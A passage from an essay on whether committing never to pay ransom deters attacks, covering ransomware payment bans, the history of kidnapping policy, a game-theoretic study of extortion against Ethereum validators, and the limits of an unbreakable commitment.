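One victim's refusal to pay does little to discourage ransomware attacks, and a hospital that can't read its patients' records has a strong reason to pay. Some governments have therefore taken the decision away from victims. North Carolina and Florida forbid state agencies and local governments to pay. In July 2025 the British government announced plans for a similar ban covering public bodies, including the National Health Service and local councils, and operators of critical national infrastructure. Other organisations would have to tell the government before they paid.

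A ban of this kind adopts the suggestion to punish officials who break the pledge. It may also help an official who wants to refuse, just as the sign on a truck saying that the driver can't open the lock helps the driver. But a government that can pass such a law can also make an exception to it when an attack threatens lives, and attackers may count on that.

It is hard to measure whether these laws work, because victims often keep attacks and payments secret, and many of the published payment rates come from companies that sell help with ransomware. The history of kidnapping gives some reason to doubt that they do. Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect, and Jenkins warns that such laws may just drive negotiations underground. If the law bars only public bodies from paying, attackers may turn to private companies, as the guerrillas did in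 Argentina. Attackers who send the same software to thousands of organisations without checking who receives it will still hit hospitals.

Victims also hesitate to pay because the attacker may take the money and keep the key, or come back for more. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) shows how criminals might overcome this hesitation. Ethereum is a blockchain that relies on computers called validators, whose owners each deposit 32 units of its currency. If a validator appears to cheat, the network takes at least a thirty-second of the deposit. A criminal who steals a validator's signing key can't withdraw the deposit, but can make the validator appear to cheat.

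The criminal could therefore demand a ransom through a smart contract, which would release the validator safely if the owner paid by the deadline and trigger the penalty otherwise. Bhudia's team concluded that in many situations the owner would do best to pay in full. They were modelling a possible attack, and they warned the Ethereum Foundation about it. The contract makes both the threat and the promise to leave the victim alone after payment credible. Technology that lets a target commit to refusing ransom may therefore help attackers at least as much.

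### An agent that could not break its word

Every government that has pledged to refuse ransom could have broken its pledge, so the history of kidnapping can't show how many kidnappers an unbreakable pledge would have deterred. The United States announced a policy of refusal, but it secretly sold arms for hostages, exchanged prisoners for a captured soldier and let families pay. Jenkins says that the distinctions between what it refused and what it allowed make sense only in the light of American history. Kidnappers who saw them as inconsistencies had good reason to doubt the pledge, and Lapan and Sandler's model would predict that a doubted pledge has little effect. The pledge's weak effect is therefore poor evidence against the claim that a perfectly committed agent would receive fewer threats.

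But a perfect commitment would influence only people who knew about it and wanted something from the agent that made it. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, and Jenkins thinks they probably didn't understand American policy. Other kidnappers wanted concessions from a different government, or held hostages as shields against bombing. In 118 cases the kidnappers are unknown, but Jenkins believes most were criminal gangs that wanted cash and didn't care who paid it. An agent that could never give in would face the same problem if it had friends who might pay to save it.

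An unbreakable commitment also prevents the agent from making an exception when refusing turns out far worse than it expected. In the example of the important hostages, a government that can break its pledge loses 110 by doing so, while one that can't loses 550. The second government does better in such cases only if kidnappers seize important hostages from it less than a fifth as often as from the first. Kidnappers who want publicity would have no reason to seize fewer of them, since important hostages attract the most attention.
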